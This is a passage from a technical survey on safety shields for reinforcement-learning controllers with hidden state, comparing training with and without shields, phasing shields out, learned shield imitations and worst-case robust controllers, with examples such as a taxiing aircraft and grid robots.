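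The backward test would remove most of this computing time. At a billion multiplications per second, a million training steps would take about 33 seconds per action on the obstacle grid and half an hour per action on the fuel grid. If these operation counts hold in practice, a designer could train under the exact rule wherever error rates can vary independently. A weaker training shield would then be useful mainly where the strong shield must still solve linear programs, for example because error rates are linked across states.

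### Where the guarantee comes from

The two safety theorems of Scarbro and Mangal apply to every action the shield admits, however the controller chooses among them. The safety proof for Goodall's recovery-based shield likewise holds even if the controller is an arbitrary neural network. Training can change how often a machine fails or gets stuck, but the guarantee depends only on the shield running at the time.

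| Shield in training | Shield in operation | Guarantee in training | Guarantee in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Polytope | None | The polytope shield's |
| Single-belief | Polytope | Only if the estimated error rates are correct | The polytope shield's |
| Support, then phased out | None | The support shield's, until the phase-out begins | None |
| Polytope, which also labels examples | A network that imitates it | The polytope shield's | None without separate verification |

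The missing guarantee during training matters little in a simulator, where a crash only wastes time, but much more when a real machine learns by trial and error.

Retraining the controller can invalidate a conformal shield's confidence level, because the new controller may visit states in different proportions than the old one did. It doesn't invalidate the polytope shield's intervals.

### Training without a shield

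A controller trained without a shield never has an action blocked. When Scarbro and Mangal trained their controller, a taxiing run that reached its end earned 12 points, and a failure lost 10. No run could get stuck, so nothing in training discouraged the controller from entering situations where a shield would block every action. If a shield had ended a run after 10 steps, that run would have earned only 1 point. The controller could then have learned to stay in situations where the shield allows at least one action.

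These controllers also had little training. The share of actions they chose at random started at 100%, fell by 0.5% after each run, and was still about 8% after 500 runs. More training might have changed the failure rates and the stuck rates in the shield comparison.

In the tests, the simulation replaced each blocked action with a random admitted one. If an aircraft is at the far left and pointing straight ahead, and the shield blocks a left turn but admits the other two actions, the replacement is to go straight half the time, although only a right turn points the aircraft back towards the centre. The controller's network already gives a value to each action, so the simulation could have used the admitted action with the highest value. This would take almost no computation and keep the guarantee.

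A controller that keeps proposing blocked actions can also make a machine move back and forth. Suppose the earlier robot in a row of four cells has a support shield and a controller that always proposes moving forward. If the robot could be in cell 1, 2 or 3, the shield allows the move, and the robot could then be in cell 2, 3 or 4. The shield blocks the next forward move because of the drop after cell 4, and the robot eventually moves back. The possible cells are 1, 2 and 3 again, and the cycle repeats.

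Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, call this behaviour chattering. They studied it on a small drone with a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of choosing from a list of actions. A controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was active. Training with the filter made the flight smoother and more accurate.

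### Training with the shield in the loop

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues analyse three changes to training:

1. The filter corrects unsafe actions before the machine carries them out.
2. The controller loses reward in proportion to the size of each correction.
3. Each run starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe path.

Together, the first and third changes prevent safety violations during training. In the drone experiments, the changes also reduced the training needed and improved the final performance under the filter.

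The first change on its own can make a controller dependent on the shield. Many learning algorithms must record the action the controller proposed together with the result of the action the machine took. Suppose the taxiing controller proposes a left turn at the far left of the taxiway, and the shield replaces it with a right turn. The aircraft stays on the taxiway, so the controller learns that proposing a left turn there works well. Without the shield, the same proposal would take the aircraft off the taxiway.

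The second change discourages such proposals. A shield that only admits or blocks actions has no correction to measure, but it could penalize an action based on how far its lowest score falls below β. With β = 0.9, a score of 0.89 would incur a much smaller penalty than a score of 0.4. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues caution that the penalty's weight affects what the controller learns, and that the trained controller may still propose unsafe actions.

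A safety filter does not have to reduce a controller's eventual performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a system can learn safety and task performance separately and still converge to behaviour that is both safe and optimal for the task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues similarly show that, when a machine's state is visible, the best policy under their shield is nearly as good as the best safe policy.

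This shield limits the controller's total risk over a run. Suppose the remaining limit is 5%, and an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. The controller could set the limit to 2% in one state and 8% in the other, since the average is still 5%. Neither limit can be lower than the shield's upper bound on the lowest achievable risk in that state. The total risk stays within the original limit in both training and operation.

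These results don't show that training under a polytope shield would be equally harmless. The controller can't learn the best behaviour if that behaviour needs an action that the exact rule would allow but the polytope shield blocks.

### Switching from a cheap shield to a strong one

If the single-belief and polytope shields use the same threshold, the polytope shield blocks every action that the single-belief shield blocks. A controller that relied on the single-belief shield during training is therefore still protected from the same mistakes. The problem is that the polytope shield also blocks other actions, and the controller has had no chance to adapt to this.

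The published tests used controllers trained without a shield. In the taxiing tests, 1% of runs got stuck with the single-belief shield at β = 0.90 and 21.5% with the polytope shield. A controller trained under the single-belief shield might do better with the polytope shield, because it would have learned to avoid some situations where both shields block every action. It might also do worse, if it had learned to depend on actions that the polytope shield blocks.

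No published study appears to have tested a controller that learned under a weaker belief shield and then operated under a stronger one. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robots that compete with opponents, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and operation. Its controllers learn to avoid unnecessary interventions by the filter, and a different filter might intervene in different situations.

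A designer can reduce the mismatch by making the sampling shield stricter. In the taxiing model, the sampled and polytope scores differ by 0.05 on average, so a sampling shield with β = 0.95 might be a reasonable training substitute for a polytope shield with β = 0.90, although the two would still disagree badly at times.

Another option is to use the stronger polytope shield only for the last part of training. On the obstacle grid, 450 runs with the single-belief shield followed by 50 with the polytope shield would take about 13 minutes of shield time, compared with 2.2 hours for 500 runs with the polytope shield. Fifty runs may not be enough for the controller to adapt, so this would need testing.

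### Phasing the shield out

A designer may also want to remove a shield after training, for example because it blocks too many safe actions. Carr and colleagues tested this with support shields on six grid tasks. They computed each shield in a few minutes before training, so it added little computation to each step.

In the main experiments, the controllers learned over 5,000 runs of at most 100 steps, using an algorithm called REINFORCE that adjusts the controller after each run according to the rewards it received. The table gives the number of runs with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks:

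| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The sudden switch came after 1,000 runs. All 1,867 violations must therefore have happened in the remaining 4,000 runs, a rate of about 47%. The controllers trained without a shield had violations in 63% of all their runs, so the protected start helped only moderately.

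The phased-out shield worked much better. Carr and colleagues applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. When a shield always blocks an action, the controller never sees where that action leads. During the phase-out, the controller occasionally takes the action and receives a negative reward, so it can learn to avoid the action before the shield is gone.

The guarantee disappears long before the phase-out ends. If the shield is active at each step with probability 0.9, the chance that it is active throughout a 20-step run is only 12%, and at 0.99 it is still 82%. The low count of five violations after learning is encouraging, but it comes from six simulated tasks and doesn't put a bound on the risk in others.

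Shields also helped the controllers learn faster. On the obstacle task, an unshielded controller acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it received the goal reward much more often and had more to learn from.

Shielding helped less when dangers were rare or the goal was hard to find. When the task was to evade another robot, random actions reached the goal in about 1% of runs without a shield and 8% with one. The shield mostly blocked moves with a very low chance of collision and improved learning only slightly. In the experiments by Carr and colleagues, deep Q-networks, the type of controller that Scarbro and Mangal use, struggled to find the best behaviour even with a shield.

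Much of the difficulty came from the hidden state. When Carr and colleagues made the state visible, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy on every task, even without a shield. Giving the controller the list of possible states also helped, but less than the shield did. A belief shield could pass its current belief to the controller. Scarbro and Mangal's controllers receive only the last ten pairs of observations and actions, so they cannot use anything earlier in the run.

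This use of support shields would not work for the taxiing aircraft, because its support shield stops almost every run and would leave the controller with almost nothing to learn from.

### Replacing the shield with a network

A neural network could learn to predict which actions the polytope shield would allow. The shield would first label a large set of example histories, and the trained network would then make each decision in a small fraction of the time the shield needs. On the obstacle grid, labelling 100,000 histories at one polytope call each would take about 18 hours on one core. Separate cores could label different runs in parallel.

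The shield's guarantee would not apply to the network. The network could wrongly allow an action, and ordinary tests can miss errors that occur mainly in rare situations. Suppose one decision in 1,000 involves an aircraft close to the edge of the taxiway, and the network gets every such decision wrong. It would still have about a 5% chance of getting 3,000 random test decisions all correct. The error rate would also rise if a new controller brought the aircraft to the edge more often.

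Other learned shields have no exact shield to imitate. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis train shields for teams of cooperating agents without a model of the environment or a list of unsafe states. The agents can see the full state, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a camera like the taxiing aircraft's. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) works with visual observations by learning a simplified model of the environment for the shield to use. An error in that model can make a dangerous action look safe.

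*FAITH* (2026) trains a controller through a safety filter that is also being trained. The controller learns only from task rewards, while a separate component learns to estimate danger and trains the filter. The deployed system uses only the controller and the filter. The paper proves an equivalence result for a perfect filter, but states that this is not a guarantee for the deployed controller because the learned filter is only approximate.

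A network that imitates the polytope shield may therefore be more useful in training than in operation. It would block roughly the same actions, so the controller could adapt to the shield without the long training time. The polytope shield would then replace the network in operation. The network's errors could leave the controller less well adapted, but they would not weaken the guarantee.

Designers can also make the strong shield faster to compute. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) divide a shield for several agents into parts, which reduces its computation time from hours to seconds. Designers can then use the same shield in both training and operation.

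### Training against the worst error rates

A controller can also have a guarantee without a shield if a designer can calculate its performance under the worst admissible error rates. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) makes this calculation possible by searching for finite-state controllers, which have a fixed number of memory states. The current memory state determines the action, and each new reading determines the next memory state.

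A controller with five memory states in the 16-state taxiing model gives 80 combinations of position and memory. Let Fₖ(s, m) be the highest probability of failure within k steps from state s and memory state m. If m leads to action a, and m′ is the next memory state after reading o, then

Fₖ(s, m) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · max Σₒ Z(o|s′) Fₖ₋₁(s′, m′).

The maximum is over all sets of rates that lie within their intervals and sum to 1. F is always 1 in the failure state. Suppose the reading "centre" has a rate between 33% and 43% and leads to a 50% risk of failure, while every other reading leads to a 10% risk. The worst case uses 43% for "centre", so the risk is 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.1, or about 27%.

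Repeating this for 20 steps gives an upper limit on the controller's risk over the whole run. This could be much lower than the limit derived from the polytope shield's bound. Like the backward test, it still holds if the true rates stay fixed, but may then be too pessimistic.

The same calculation is impractical for the networks of Scarbro and Mangal, which have about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible inputs in the taxiing model. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning* notes that the performance of a recurrent neural network (a network with its own memory) can only be estimated by simulation. It therefore uses such networks to help find finite-state controllers, whose worst-case performance it can compute exactly.

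*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) trains finite-state controllers for a machine that doesn't know which of several possible models describes its environment. For example, an obstacle might be in any of three places. Each round of training finds the model in which the current controller performs worst, then improves the controller on that model. In the experiments, the resulting controllers had better worst-case performance than the alternatives and also performed better on models not used in training.

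A designer could train the taxiing network in a similar way by searching for the worst table of error rates, training on it and then searching again. The search that Scarbro and Mangal used for their adversarial tests takes 500 runs, as many as training the controller. With the polytope shield in the loop, ten such searches would take up to 2.3 hours for the taxiing model and 22 hours for the obstacle grid, in addition to the training time.
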